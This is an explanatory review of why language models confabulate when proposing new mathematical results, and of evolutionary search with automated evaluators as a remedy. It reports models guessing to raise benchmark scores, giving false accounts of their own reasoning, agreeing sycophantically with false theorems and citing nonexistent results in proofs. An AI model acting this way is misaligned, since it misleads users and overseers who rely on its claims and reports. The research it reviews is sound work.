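# Why language models confabulate when asked for new verifiable ideas, and evolutionary search as a proposed remedy

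## The claim and the argument for the remedy

Large language models can state false things as fluently and confidently as true ones, which is a problem for researchers who use them to look for new results in mathematics and computer science. Many researchers call this hallucination, and others call it confabulation. One proposed remedy is to stop relying on the model to decide what is correct. The model only suggests candidates, usually short computer programs. A separate program runs and scores each candidate, and the best ones go back to the model as material for the next round.

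The founding statement of this remedy comes from the paper on FunSearch, a system that Google DeepMind announced in December 2023. In *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models*, Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues argued that open problems require new ideas that are verifiably correct, and that these are very hard for language models to produce because the models "tend to confabulate or ultimately fall short of going beyond existing results". *FunSearch*, DeepMind's announcement of the work (Fawzi and Romera Paredes, 2023), made much the same point using the word "hallucinate".

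That sentence covers two different failures. Asked to beat a record, a model may present a solution that breaks the rules of the problem, or a correct solution that someone published years ago. Checking for correctness catches only the first failure. Detecting the second requires comparing the solution with the existing record.

Liu, Tong and colleagues (2024), a group in Hong Kong and Shenzhen, reached a similar position in *Evolution of Heuristics*, by their own account independently of FunSearch. They wanted models to design heuristics, which are practical rules for finding good solutions without a guarantee of the best one. They wrote that standalone models "can be insufficient for producing novel and useful ideas beyond existing knowledge". A standalone model answers a prompt with no outside program to check the answer or return the result. Their wording is milder than DeepMind's and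 concerns novelty and usefulness, without mentioning falsehood.

Neither introduction supports its claim with an experiment. The FunSearch paper cites two 2023 studies of ChatGPT, a broad evaluation and a catalogue of failures, while the Evolution of Heuristics paper cites a 2023 paper by Mahowald and colleagues. The claim also reflects the models available then. FunSearch ran on Codey, a coding version of Google's PaLM 2, and Evolution of Heuristics ran on GPT-3.5-turbo.

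### Sampling and confabulation

*Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) describes a language model as a conditional probability distribution, P(wₙ₊₁ | w₁ … wₙ), in which each w is a token (a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark). Given the text so far, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. The surrounding software draws one token from that distribution, adds it to the text and repeats the process, without checking the text against the world at any step.

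Because a language model draws each token at random, the same prompt can lead to different answers. Shanahan and his co-authors illustrate this with the game of twenty questions. A user asks a chatbot to think of an object, asks yes-or-no questions about it, then gives up and asks what it was. If the user regenerates that last reply, the chatbot will sometimes name a different object that fits its earlier answers equally well, because it had never chosen one. This variation is a defect when someone wants a fact, but useful when someone wants a thousand different candidates.

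A confabulation is a fluent statement that a model presents as true without adequate support. NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024), a guide from the US standards agency, defines the term slightly differently, as "confidently stated but erroneous or false content", and includes outputs that contradict the prompt or the model's own earlier statements. It attributes confabulation to next-token prediction, which can produce both accurate and inaccurate text. An unsupported guess that turns out to be true is a confabulation under the first definition but not under NIST's. The difference matters for discovery because the aim of the search is to produce such guesses.

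Confabulation is easily confused with other kinds of error. A model may repeat a falsehood from its training data. Shanahan and his co-authors imagine a model whose training ended before Argentina won the 2022 football World Cup, and which still names France as champion. That answer is based on evidence that is out of date. A model may also make an ordinary error in carrying out a well-grounded idea, such as an indexing mistake in a program that follows a sensible plan.

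A false statement is not always a lie. *When Do Large Language Models Exhibit Unsolicited Deception?* (2025) calls an output deceptive if it both conveys the opposite of a truth available to the system from its training data or context and would serve the system's instructed goal if a trusting reader acted on it. Confabulation does not meet the first condition, because the model has no such truth to contradict.

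Resampling helps distinguish false answers that are made up, mistaken or deceptive. Shanahan and colleagues expect made-up answers to vary widely in meaning across samples, and answers that rest on something like a false belief stored in the model's weights to stay much the same. Deceptive answers may also stay the same within one conversation, but they should change between conversations, since a good deception depends on what the listener already knows.

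*Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, *Nature*, 2024) defines a confabulation as a wrong answer that is also arbitrary, meaning that it changes with irrelevant details such as the random seed, the number that starts the random draws. For example, a model asked for the target of the drug sotorasib sometimes answers KRAS G12C, which is correct, and sometimes KRAS G12D. The definition excludes consistent errors from bad training data, lies in pursuit of a reward, and systematic failures of reasoning. *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* (2026) also uses the term in this narrow sense.

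The narrow definition makes confabulation measurable. Farquhar and his co-authors sampled ten answers to each question, grouped them by meaning and computed how widely they spread over the groups. Across 30 combinations of tasks and models, this spread separated wrong answers from right ones with an average score of 0.790, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A version based on wording instead of meaning scored 0.691. The researchers took this as a sign that arbitrary answers make up a large share of models' errors.

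The measurement suits questions with one right answer. It works poorly for requests for new ideas, because two good heuristics can differ completely without either being harmfully arbitrary. It also fails to detect a faulty construction that a model proposes every time. The FunSearch paper describes a component that guards against both "confabulations and incorrect ideas", so its remedy does not need to distinguish between them.

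### What "new" and "verifiable" require

Romera-Paredes and colleagues test for novelty by checking whether a result beats the best one known. They reason that the model can't have retrieved such a result from its training data. This is strong evidence that the result itself is new, but it is harder to tell how much of the thinking behind it is new.

According to Google Research's *AI as a research partner*, either a computer must confirm a proof of correctness in mathematics with no human involved, or an expert must certify the result. FunSearch's experiments sampled on the order of a million programs from the model. No expert will read that many, so only the computer's check is practical inside the search loop.

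FunSearch's main example, the cap set problem, shows how little computation such a check can take. The problem uses vectors whose entries are 0, 1 or 2, added modulo 3, so that 1 + 2 = 0. A cap set is a collection of these vectors in which no three sum to zero. In two dimensions, (0,0), (0,1), (1,0) and (1,1) form a cap set. Adding (2,2) breaks the property, because (0,0) + (1,1) + (2,2) = (3,3), which is zero modulo 3. A model could fluently claim that the five vectors form a cap set, but a few lines of code would be enough to refute it.

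The check stays fast as the problem grows. A collection of 500 vectors contains about 20.7 million triples, which a computer can go through quickly. Finding a large cap set is much harder. Mathematicians know the exact maximum size only up to six dimensions, and in eight dimensions the FunSearch paper puts the number of possibilities at around 3 to the power 1,600. The paper calls such problems "easy to evaluate" and "hard to solve". The check can confirm that a collection is a cap set of a certain size, but it can't show that no larger one exists.

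Less can be verified about heuristics. In online bin packing, a program must place each item in a bin as it arrives and use as few bins as possible. A computer can confirm that a packing is valid and count the bins, but the count on the test instances doesn't guarantee how the program will perform on others.

### Evaluators and evolutionary search

An evaluator is a program that runs a candidate, rejects it if it is invalid and otherwise scores it. FunSearch's evaluator discards any program that exceeds its time or memory limit or returns an invalid output. The model therefore contributes a program, such as one for building a cap set, rather than a claim about the program's quality. Any praise the model might add has no effect on the score.

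An evolutionary search repeats a cycle of selection and variation. In Liu and colleagues' version, the model writes a small population of heuristics, 10 or 20 in their experiments, and the evaluator scores each one. The software then picks some of them, favouring the higher-ranked, and prompts the model to modify them or write a contrasting one. After the new heuristics are scored, the software keeps the best of the old and new for the next generation. Independent sampling is the simpler alternative, in which the model gets the same prompt many times, with no feedback between attempts, and the best-scoring answer is kept.

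Genetic programming evolved programs long before language models were used to vary them. It usually relies on random edits, which tend to break code. Lehman, Jain and colleagues (2022), in *Evolution through Large Models*, replaced random editing with a language model trained on the changes that human programmers make to files. In one test, they planted up to five bugs in a short program and asked for a repair in a single step. With all five bugs present, random mutation failed in each of 100,000 trials, while a model of 300 million parameters could still repair the program. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) describes the same approach in AlphaEvolve, DeepMind's successor to FunSearch, in which the model makes informed edits to the code and the evaluator's scores determine which programs are developed further.

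Lehman and colleagues also wrote that neither conventional evolution nor the model alone "could generate anything close" to what the two produced together. They reasoned that the programs they wanted, designs for simulated walking robots, lay outside the model's training data. The bug test supports only the part of this claim about conventional evolution, because it compares the model with random edits and doesn't measure how the model would do without evolutionary search.

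### The argument in steps

The case for the remedy has four premises and a conclusion:

1. A standalone model seldom produces ideas that are both new and correct, and it cannot reliably separate its correct ideas from the others.
2. For some problems, a program can check a proposed answer cheaply.
3. Checking removes the false candidates.
4. Feeding the best survivors back to the model produces progress that sampling alone would not.

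So, for problems of this kind, a model combined with an evaluator and an evolutionary search can find new knowledge.

The argument depends on the word "seldom" in premise 1. If the model never produced a good new idea, or even a small step towards one, the evaluator would have nothing to accept. Romera-Paredes and colleagues describe their model as a source of varied programs "with occasionally interesting ideas". The rest of premise 1, that the model cannot reliably sort its own ideas, makes an outside check necessary. *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) explains that in AlphaEvolve the results of running a program replace subjective judgement by people or models, so the search can go on for a long time without hallucinations misdirecting it.

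Premise 2 limits where the argument applies. *AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ et al., 2025) names the need for an automated evaluator as its system's main limitation, because many experiments in the natural sciences have to be done by hand. The FunSearch paper gives narrower conditions, saying that its method works best when the evaluator is efficient, the score is "rich" enough to register small improvements, and a person can supply a skeleton, the fixed part of the program around the piece that the model may rewrite. It places theorem proving outside its scope for lack of a rich score. A proof checker, software that accepts a proof only if every step follows by formal rules, would satisfy premises 2 and 3 very well, but with only a pass or fail, the search can't distinguish a nearly finished proof from a hopeless one.

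Premise 3 holds only as far as the evaluator tests the property that people want. If it passes a candidate that lacks the property (a false acceptance), the search will then build on that candidate. Early in their paper, Novikov and colleagues write that automatic evaluation lets AlphaEvolve "avoid any incorrect suggestions" from the underlying model. Later they make the weaker and safer claim that the use of code and programmatic scoring lets it "substantially sidestep LLM hallucinations".

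Only premise 4 gives a reason to use evolutionary search. Premises 1 to 3 on their own support a simpler remedy, which is to sample answers independently and evaluate them at the end. If each answer has a chance p of being a new and correct solution, then n independent answers contain at least one with probability 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. For a million samples, this probability is about 63% if p is one in a million and about 0.1% if p is one in a billion.

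Feedback helps if a good solution can be reached in steps that each improve the score. Suppose a record-breaking program differs from the starting program by ten changes, and the model has a 1 in 100 chance of making each one. If the changes are independent, the chance of making all ten in a single answer is 1 in 10²⁰. If each change raises the score and the search keeps it, the search needs about 100 attempts per change, or about 1,000 in total. But if the score rises only once all ten changes are in place, the evaluator can't identify useful partial steps, and most of the advantage disappears. The FunSearch paper therefore calls for a rich score, meaning one that measures partial improvement.

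Later papers confidently repeat premise 4. Novikov and colleagues say that the evolutionary procedure gets significantly better results from the base model than repeated sampling does. *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* holds that a model improves validated code far more reliably than it writes good code from scratch. *Scientific Algorithm Discovery by Augmenting AlphaEvolve with Deep Research* (2025) holds that models alone are unlikely to make substantive advances when the search space (the set of all candidates that a formulation of the problem allows) is vast.

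Some early evidence came from the Hong Kong group itself. In *Algorithm Evolution Using Large Language Model*, Liu, Tong and colleagues (2023) evolved rules for the travelling salesman problem, the task of finding the shortest route through a set of places. The evolved rules beat both a simple greedy rule and the rules that a model wrote on direct instruction. But the evolved rules came from many attempts, with scoring and feedback along the way, and the comparison with direct instruction doesn't show which of these helped. To isolate the effect of feedback, both methods would need the same model, evaluator and number of calls.

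## Why a model asserts ideas it cannot support

According to premise 1, a standalone model cannot reliably tell which of its ideas are correct. Researchers have proposed several causes, but most of their evidence comes from questions with known answers, such as people's birthdays. When a model is asked for a new idea, no training text states the answer, so these causes may not explain false theorems as well as they explain false birthdays.

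### False statements from true training text

During pretraining, a language model learns to predict the next token across a very large body of text. Post-training then adjusts it to give useful answers, often by rewarding responses that human raters prefer. Kalai and Vempala showed in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) that pretraining leads to false statements even if all the training text is true.

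The argument concerns arbitrary facts, meaning those that no rule can predict. One example is a sentence about a woman who had a tuna sandwich at a certain restaurant last Tuesday. A good predictor of text has to give such sentences some probability, because people write them. But almost any sentence of this kind that a model makes up will be false.

How often this happens depends on how much the training text leaves out. Kalai and Vempala estimate this with a method that goes back to Alan Turing. The share of facts that appear exactly once in a sample is close to the probability that the next fact will be new. If half of the lunches in the training text appear only once, about half of the lunches in future text will be new. A calibrated model, one whose probabilities match real frequencies, must then assign about half of its probability to claims about lunches that are not in its training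 text. The text doesn't show which of these claims are true, and far more of them are false, so about half of the claims about lunches that the model generates will be false.

The formal bound holds with probability at least 1 − δ:

H ≥ M − C − 3r/δ − √(6 ln(6/δ) / n)

- H is the hallucination rate, the probability that the model generates a false statement of the kind in question.
- M is the number of facts that appear exactly once in the training text, divided by n, the number of training documents.
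- C is the model's miscalibration, which runs from 0 to 1.
- r is an upper limit on the ratio of true statements to plausible false ones.
- δ is the accepted risk that the bound fails.

For a billion documents, one true statement per million false ones, and a 1% risk of failure, the last two terms add up to about 0.0005. That leaves roughly M − C, so a well-calibrated model's error rate is at least about the share of facts that appear only once.

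The bound assumes that every unseen statement is equally likely to be true. If people have predictable eating habits, for example, a model can learn them and make fewer errors. The bound also excludes systematic facts, which follow rules. Kalai and Vempala see no statistical reason for a model to get 572 < 120523 wrong, even if nobody has ever written it down. The bound doesn't explain invented references either, because most publications appear in many places online, so M should be low for them. Kalai and Vempala suggest that limited capacity may be the cause, since a model has to store an enormous number of titles and other facts in its weights.

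### Generating is at least as hard as classifying

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) extended the analysis from arbitrary facts to errors in general. They proved that a model that does badly at judging whether a given statement is valid must also do badly at generating valid statements.

The proof turns the language model into a classifier. Suppose there are |V| valid statements and |E| plausible errors. The test consists half of valid statements, drawn as often as they occur in the training distribution, and half of errors, drawn uniformly at random. The classifier accepts a statement if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, and rejects it otherwise. Then:

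generation error ≥ 2 × classification error − |V|/|E| − c

Generation error is the probability that the model produces an error when it generates text. Classification error is the share of the test that the classifier gets wrong. The term c is a weak measure of miscalibration, equal to the difference between the total probability the model gives to the accepted statements and the total the training distribution gives them. Pretraining tends to make c small, because if c were large, rescaling the model's probabilities would improve its predictions.

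The classifier can fail in two ways, and both lead to generation errors. If it accepts an error, that error makes up only 1/(2|E|) of the test but has a probability above 1/|E| under the model, so it adds at least twice as much to the generation error as to the classification error. If the classifier rejects many valid statements, a calibrated model must place a matching amount of probability on rejected statements. Each rejected statement has a probability of at most 1/|E|, so the valid ones have a total probability of at most |V|/|E|, and the rest of the probability on rejected statements goes to errors.

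The bound can be very tight, as it is for a model with no information about someone's birthday. The model gives each of the 365 dates a probability of 1/365. There are 364 wrong dates, so the threshold is 1/364, and the classifier rejects every date, including the right one. It gets half of the test wrong, and c is zero. By the bound, the generation error is at least 1 − 1/364, or 99.725%. The actual error is 364/365, or 99.726%.

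This reduction covers errors that don't come from missing facts. Some occur because a model represents a problem poorly. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 ten times how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", and it answered 2 or 3 each time. Counting letters is hard partly because a token may span several of them. DeepSeek-R1, a model that writes out intermediate reasoning, spelled the word letter by letter and got the right answer. Models also make errors on problems that no feasible computation can solve, such as breaking a secure cipher, and on prompts unlike anything in the training text.

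Whether confabulation is inevitable depends partly on how one treats abstention. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) recounts a proof by Xu and colleagues (2024) that no language model can agree with a computable standard of truth on every input. Kalai and colleagues counter that a system could avoid false statements by looking up a fixed list of questions, doing arithmetic with a calculator, and otherwise outputting "I don't know", though it would predict text very poorly. Their bound applies to calibrated models before post-training, which can break the calibration.

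### Rewards for guessing

Post-training could teach a model to abstain when it lacks support for an answer, but Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests discourage this. Most tests award one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so guessing can raise a model's score. Developers then use these scores to choose among models and training methods.

Suppose a model's best answer has a 20% chance of being right. If a right answer scores 1 point and an error or abstention scores 0, answering averages 0.2 points, which is better than abstaining. If each error instead loses 3 points, answering averages 0.2 × 1 − 0.8 × 3 = −2.2 points, and abstaining is better. With a penalty of L points, answering is better only if the chance of being right is above L/(1 + L), which is 75% for a penalty of 3.

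Kalai and colleagues reviewed ten influential benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for abstaining. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary of the work for general readers, illustrates the effect on rankings with results from SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. The older model, o4-mini, got 24% right and 75% wrong, and abstained on 1%. GPT-5-thinking-mini got 22% right and 26% wrong, and abstained on 52%. o4-mini ranks slightly higher on accuracy, but if each error subtracts one point, it averages −0.51 and GPT-5-thinking-mini averages −0.04.

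These results establish that common tests reward guessing, but not that the reward causes models to guess. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) points out that Kalai and colleagues name two contributors, the model's inability to retrieve a fact and its incentive not to abstain, but do not separate them empirically. The evidence on post-training is mixed. Kalai and colleagues cite studies in which training on human preferences reduced common misconceptions, but GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions after pretraining and less so after reinforcement learning. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) says the effect of such training on hallucination is still debated.

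*Incentives or Ontology?* (2025) rejects the incentive account altogether. It argues that a model only computes the next token and does not choose between answering and abstaining, so incentives can change the style of its output but not the need to produce output. This is a fair warning against treating a model like a nervous student, but "I don't know" is also a sequence of tokens, and training can make it more or less probable. The gap between 1% and 52% abstention on the same questions is hard to explain as a difference in style.

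Stating the error penalty in the prompt helps only somewhat. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026), the *Nature* version of the work by Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, tested Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 on SimpleQA with the scoring stated in each question. The models abstained more often as the penalty rose, but not often enough. With penalties of 3 and 9 points, all four scored below zero, which is worse than they would have done by always answering "I don't know".

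*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, uses 6,000 questions on 42 topics to directly measure models' tendency to guess. Its "hallucination rate" is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model fails to answer correctly, including those where it abstains. At the test's launch in November 2025, all but three models were more likely to give a wrong answer than a right one. In the SimpleQA results above, the hallucination rate is 99% for o4-mini and 33% for GPT-5-thinking-mini.

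This tendency differs too much between two models from the same developer to be a fixed property of language models. Developers can evidently train much of it away, at least for factual questions, though the figures don't show which part of the training reduced it.

A model can have a low rate without knowing much, though. In a 2026 ranking by Artificial Analysis, MiniCPM5-1B, which has only about a billion parameters, had the lowest rate, at 1%. A small model can reach such a figure by abstaining on nearly everything it would get wrong, which would make it reliable but of little use as a source of ideas.

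### Evidence from inside the model

The accounts so far consider only the text that goes into a model and the text that comes out. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) traces how features inside Claude 3.5 Haiku influence one another and the final answer. Features are patterns of internal activity that correspond to recognisable concepts.

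This model declines to answer by default. Features that promote "I can't answer" are active unless "known answer" features, which respond to familiar names, suppress them. The model answered "basketball" when asked which sport Michael Jordan plays, but declined to answer when asked about Michael Batkin, a made-up name. When the researchers artificially activated the "known answer" features, the model replied that Batkin plays chess.

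This mechanism could cause a model to confabulate without any outside interference. When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model named a famous one that he did not write. The researchers think his name was familiar enough to suppress the refusal, although the model could not recall a paper of his. Recognising a subject and recalling an answer about it are separate processes, so recognition can switch off the refusal even when recall has failed.

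Work on another model provides some support. *Entity recognition feature steering in Gemma 2 2B* notes that Ferrando and colleagues found corresponding features in Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, and confirmed by intervention that they affect its behaviour, though only in English. The Anthropic researchers caution that their method gives satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

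The same study found that a model can explain its answer with a method it did not use. To add 36 and 59, Claude 3.5 Haiku ran two processes in parallel, one estimating the rough size of the sum and the other determining its last digit. When asked how it got 95, it described the school method of adding the ones and carrying the 1. In a harder case, the researchers asked for five times the cosine of a large number, rounded down, and mentioned that they had got 4 by hand. The model could not compute the cosine. It worked backwards from the 4 to get a cosine of 0.8, then presented the result as an ordinary calculation.

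The steps in a model's argument for a new idea may therefore be plausible text written to fit the conclusion, and reading them more carefully won't reveal where the conclusion came from. The cases come from one old model, so they show that such mismatches occur but not how common they are in current systems.

### Self-review and agreement with the user

Having the model check its own answers may help somewhat. According to *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)*, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) found that larger models give fairly accurate probabilities for multiple-choice and true-or-false questions and can evaluate their own answers to some extent.

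Kalai and colleagues tested self-review on their four models. Each model answered a SimpleQA question twice, independently, and then judged whether its two answers were consistent. If they were, the model kept its first answer, and otherwise it abstained. The table gives the results without a stated penalty. The shares of wrong answers follow from the reported accuracy and the score with a one-point penalty.

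| Model | Right, no review | Wrong, no review | Right, with review | Wrong, with review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 28% | 61% | 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 44% | 42% | 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 47% | 36% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 30% | 34% | 20% |

Self-review removed between a third and two thirds of the errors, but also some right answers. One would expect this if many errors are arbitrary in the sense of Farquhar and colleagues, meaning that they change from sample to sample. Most of the remaining errors were ones the model made twice. More than a third of the answers that Claude Opus 4.5 still gave after the review were wrong.

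Asking a model to judge quality instead of consistency brings other problems. According to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), models that act as judges tend to favour longer responses even when these contain errors, and often pass answers that are fluent but wrong. Confabulated proofs are usually fluent, so a judge may pass them too. A model judging its own answer may also repeat the misunderstanding that produced the error.

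Models also tend to go along with what a user says, which researchers call sycophancy. Human raters prefer responses that agree with them, so training on their preferences can strengthen the tendency. *BrokenMath* (2025) tested this in theorem proving by using a language model to turn theorems from recent competitions into plausible but false statements, then asking models to prove them. GPT-5, the best model in the study, went along with the false statement 29% of the time instead of pointing out that it was false. Changes to the prompt and further training reduced the problem, but no method eliminated it. Another language model graded the responses, so the exact figures are somewhat uncertain, as they are with all such judges.

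### From recalled facts to new ideas

*BrokenMath* comes closer to a request for new ideas than the other evidence does, because a model can't look up a proof of a false theorem. But it uses competition problems with known solutions, and applying these accounts to open research questions is mostly inference.

The bound for facts that appear only once doesn't apply to mathematics. Kalai and Vempala ask how inventing a book title differs from writing an inequality that nobody has written before. An invented title is false unless such a book exists, but whether the inequality is true depends on the rules of arithmetic. A claim that certain vectors form a cap set is like the inequality, so a model that applied the rules perfectly could make such claims without error.

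Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, use Kalai and Vempala's framework to study output that is absent from the training data. They show that if there are a million unseen statements for every fact, then with 99% probability at least 99.99% of a model's unseen output is false. But they assume that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true, which would leave a model no grounds for preferring one new idea to another. This assumption doesn't hold in mathematics, so the theorem doesn't show that nearly all of a model's new mathematical ideas must be false. The framework also defines a fact as a statement that the source of the training text could produce, so a correct theorem that this source would never produce counts as a hallucination.

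Das and Srivastava trained very simple models, which predict each word from the previous one to six words, on 2,350 customer reviews. People and language models then judged whether the generated texts could pass as reviews, and the share of failures closely tracked the share of new texts. The experiment tested only the coherence of text from tiny models, so it doesn't settle whether the same relationship holds for mathematical ideas from large modern ones. Das and Srivastava also suggest that feedback on outputs could reduce hallucination while a model continues to produce new statements. An evaluator provides such feedback, although in FunSearch the feedback changes the prompts and not the model's weights.

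The more general link between generating and classifying probably carries over to new ideas, at least informally. The theorem compares a model with the distribution of its training text, which may contain nothing like the new idea. Still, a model that can't tell a valid construction from a slightly broken one has little to steer it towards the valid one. For new ideas, the likely causes of error are those that Kalai and colleagues list besides missing facts: a poor internal representation of the problem, computation too long for the model to carry out, and prompts far from the training text. Better reasoning can reduce the first, as it did with the letters in "DEEPSEEK", so this part of premise 1 should weaken as models improve.

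The mechanism that Anthropic found may offer even less protection against invented ideas than against invented facts, because it responds to unfamiliar names and a research question can consist entirely of familiar terms. "Cap set" and "eight dimensions" might suppress a refusal as effectively as a famous name, even when the model has no answer. Sycophancy could add to the effect, since a request for a construction that beats the record implies that one exists, but neither suggestion has been tested.

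The incentive account also applies here, but the right amount of guessing depends on L, the penalty for an error. When a mathematician has to spend a day on each false proof, L is high, and a model should usually abstain or label its idea as a guess. L is close to zero when a program can reject a bad candidate in a fraction of a second. Guessing when unsure makes a standalone model unreliable, but with such a program it is a better policy than abstaining, which would make the model a poor source of candidates.

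## How often unaided proposals turn out false

None of the works that the founding papers cite for premise 1 tests it, because none of the researchers asked a model for results that nobody yet knew and counted how many were right. The FunSearch paper cites two studies of ChatGPT. One scored the model on existing datasets for standard language tasks, and the other collected examples of its mistakes in reasoning, arithmetic, coding and facts. Liu's group cites Mahowald and colleagues, who distinguish command of a language from the ability to think with it.

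Announced successes don't provide this count either. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom discuss the mathematician Terence Tao's complaint that "Successes are announced and failures are not". Without a record of the failures, no one can calculate a success rate. The announcements also often don't make clear how much people guided the model or how much of the solution was already in the literature. In 2026, several groups therefore gave models fixed lists of problems and reported the results for all of them.

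### False, known or trivial

A proposed result can be false, already published, or true and new but too slight to interest anyone. *Guiding AI Agents to Generate Conjectures* (2026) lists almost the same defects in its instructions for AI referees: a conjecture may be false, already known, easy, or a routine variation that would teach little. Only a claim without adequate support is a confabulation, so a correct proof of a published theorem is not one, but a claim that the theorem is new would be.

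A Google DeepMind study shows how often each of these happens. In *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*, Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026) took 700 problems by the mathematician Paul Erdős that an online database listed as open. They ran Aletheia on them, an agent built on the model Gemini Deep Think. Aletheia is not a standalone model, because it includes a verifier that judges its answers. The verifier is itself an AI system that reads arguments in ordinary language. It passed 212 answers as potentially correct, and mathematicians reached a clear verdict on 200 of them:

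| Verdict | Answers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Fundamentally flawed | 137 | 68.5% |
| Correct, but only for an unintended reading of the problem | 50 | 25% |
| Correct, with a solution already in the literature | 8 | 4% |
| Correct and apparently new | 5 | 2.5% |

The team graded only the answers that passed the verifier, and more than two thirds of those were wrong. The error rate among unfiltered answers was probably higher, since a useful verifier rejects wrong answers more often than right ones.

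The model is less clearly at fault for the 50 answers that addressed an unintended reading of the problem. Some problem statements had lost a condition in transcription or were flawed in Erdős's papers. More often, a technical term had several accepted definitions, and Aletheia used a different one from the database. The resulting problem was often trivial. Formal verification does not prevent this, because a proof checker would accept a valid proof of the wrong statement.

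The experts spent longer finding out whether a correct solution was already known than checking whether it was correct. The number of apparently new solutions fell from nine to five as they found earlier work. Problem 397 turned out to be a variant of a question from a 2012 Chinese selection test for the International Mathematical Olympiad. A 1981 paper answers problem 1089 in an offhand remark, although its authors seem not to have noticed. Feng and colleagues therefore call their classification an upper bound on novelty, and *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) already puts the number of new solutions at four.

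The new solutions were also minor. The experts judged that none of the five would make a research paper on its own and that some were at the level of graduate exercises. Problem 652 follows immediately from published results. The team considered only problem 1051 to be of wider interest, and only mildly so. Mathematicians later generalised it in a paper written with the help of AI.

Dividing the 13 meaningful answers by the 700 problems does not give a valid success rate. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) cautions that the 13 include existing solutions that the system only located, and that the label "open" is unreliable. In the database, "open" means roughly that at least one mathematician searched the internet for a solution and found none. *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025) reports that GPT-5 located published solutions to ten problems that the database did not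 mark as solved.

### Proofs of unpublished results

One way to keep models from reusing published answers is to test them on problems that mathematicians have solved but whose solutions are not yet public. In *First Proof*, Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues (2026) collected ten such questions from their own research and at first released the answers only in encrypted form. Each answer was a proof of roughly five pages or less. In preliminary tests with a single attempt, the best public systems struggled with many of the questions, though the mathematicians did not formally grade these attempts. After they released the questions, an internal OpenAI model solved about five of the ten, and assessors accepted six solutions from Aletheia, according to *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research*. The organisers could not verify how much people had helped.

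In *First Proof Second Batch*, Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) ran the next round of tests themselves, on ten new problems. Two or three referees from a group of thirty experts judged each solution without knowing which system had written it. A solution passed if it was essentially flawless or needed only minor revisions.

ChatGPT 5.5 Pro was the closest of the four systems to a standalone model. It received one prompt per problem and gave one answer, with no outside program to check it. The other three were harnesses, programs that call a model many times on the same problem. The table counts the editors' decisions.

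| System | Main model | Passed | Major revisions | Rejected | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT 5.5 Pro | – | 5 | 1 | 4 | $117 |
| ProofCouncil | GPT-5.5 Pro | 6 | 1 | 2 | $3,186 |
| UCLA Moonshot Harness | GPT-5.5 Pro | 5 | 1 | 4 | $4,799 |
| Momus | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1 | 0 | 9 | $1,014 |

ProofCouncil returned nothing for one problem because of technical errors, and timeouts corrupted part of Momus's run. Even so, the repeated calls produced few extra passes. The UCLA harness passed no more problems than a single prompt to its base model and cost about 40 times as much.

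All five of ChatGPT's failures had the same weakness. At the crucial step, the argument relied on a source or a "standard" argument that did not support it:

- In metric geometry, the solution quoted a theorem from an earlier paper by Larry Guth, who had contributed the problem. The paper contains no such theorem. The invented theorem was essentially the statement to be proved, so the rest of the proof was trivial.
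- In discrete probability, the solution credited two key lemmas to papers that do not contain them. A slightly weaker version of one lemma would settle a form of an open conjecture.
- In a problem on random differential equations, the solution cited a result as true everywhere when it is true only almost everywhere. The whole difficulty of the problem lay in that gap, and a referee's report suggests that a non-expert would have had trouble finding it.
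- In a problem on matroids, which generalise the idea of linear independence, the solution appealed to standard arguments and cited important works that have no bearing on the claim.
- In a problem on von Neumann algebras, the solution cited a paper for the main technical result without showing how it applied.

These are confabulated proofs. The theorem may be true, but the text presents a claim as established when nobody has established it. Careful writing elsewhere in a solution did not indicate that it was reliable, because the systems tended to work through routine steps meticulously and pass quickly over the hardest ones.

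The prompt may have made this worse, because ChatGPT was instructed to work very hard and "not return until a complete proof is achieved", which ruled out a partial answer. Several of the harnesses' rejected solutions were presented as incomplete. One of ProofCouncil's made real progress on Guth's problem and included a clear statement that it did not prove the result. But the harnesses used different prompts and, in one case, a different model, so the comparison doesn't show how much the wording mattered.

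The referees also found much unacknowledged borrowing. Three systems passed a geometry problem by adapting a proof that its contributor, Richard Schwartz, had published for a related problem. Two of them did not cite Schwartz's paper, though they reused even its letter labels. Under the grading rules, poor citations alone could not lower a correct proof below "minor revisions", so the pass counts include these solutions. ProofCouncil, however, solved the problem on random differential equations by a different route from the human proof and established a stronger intermediate result.

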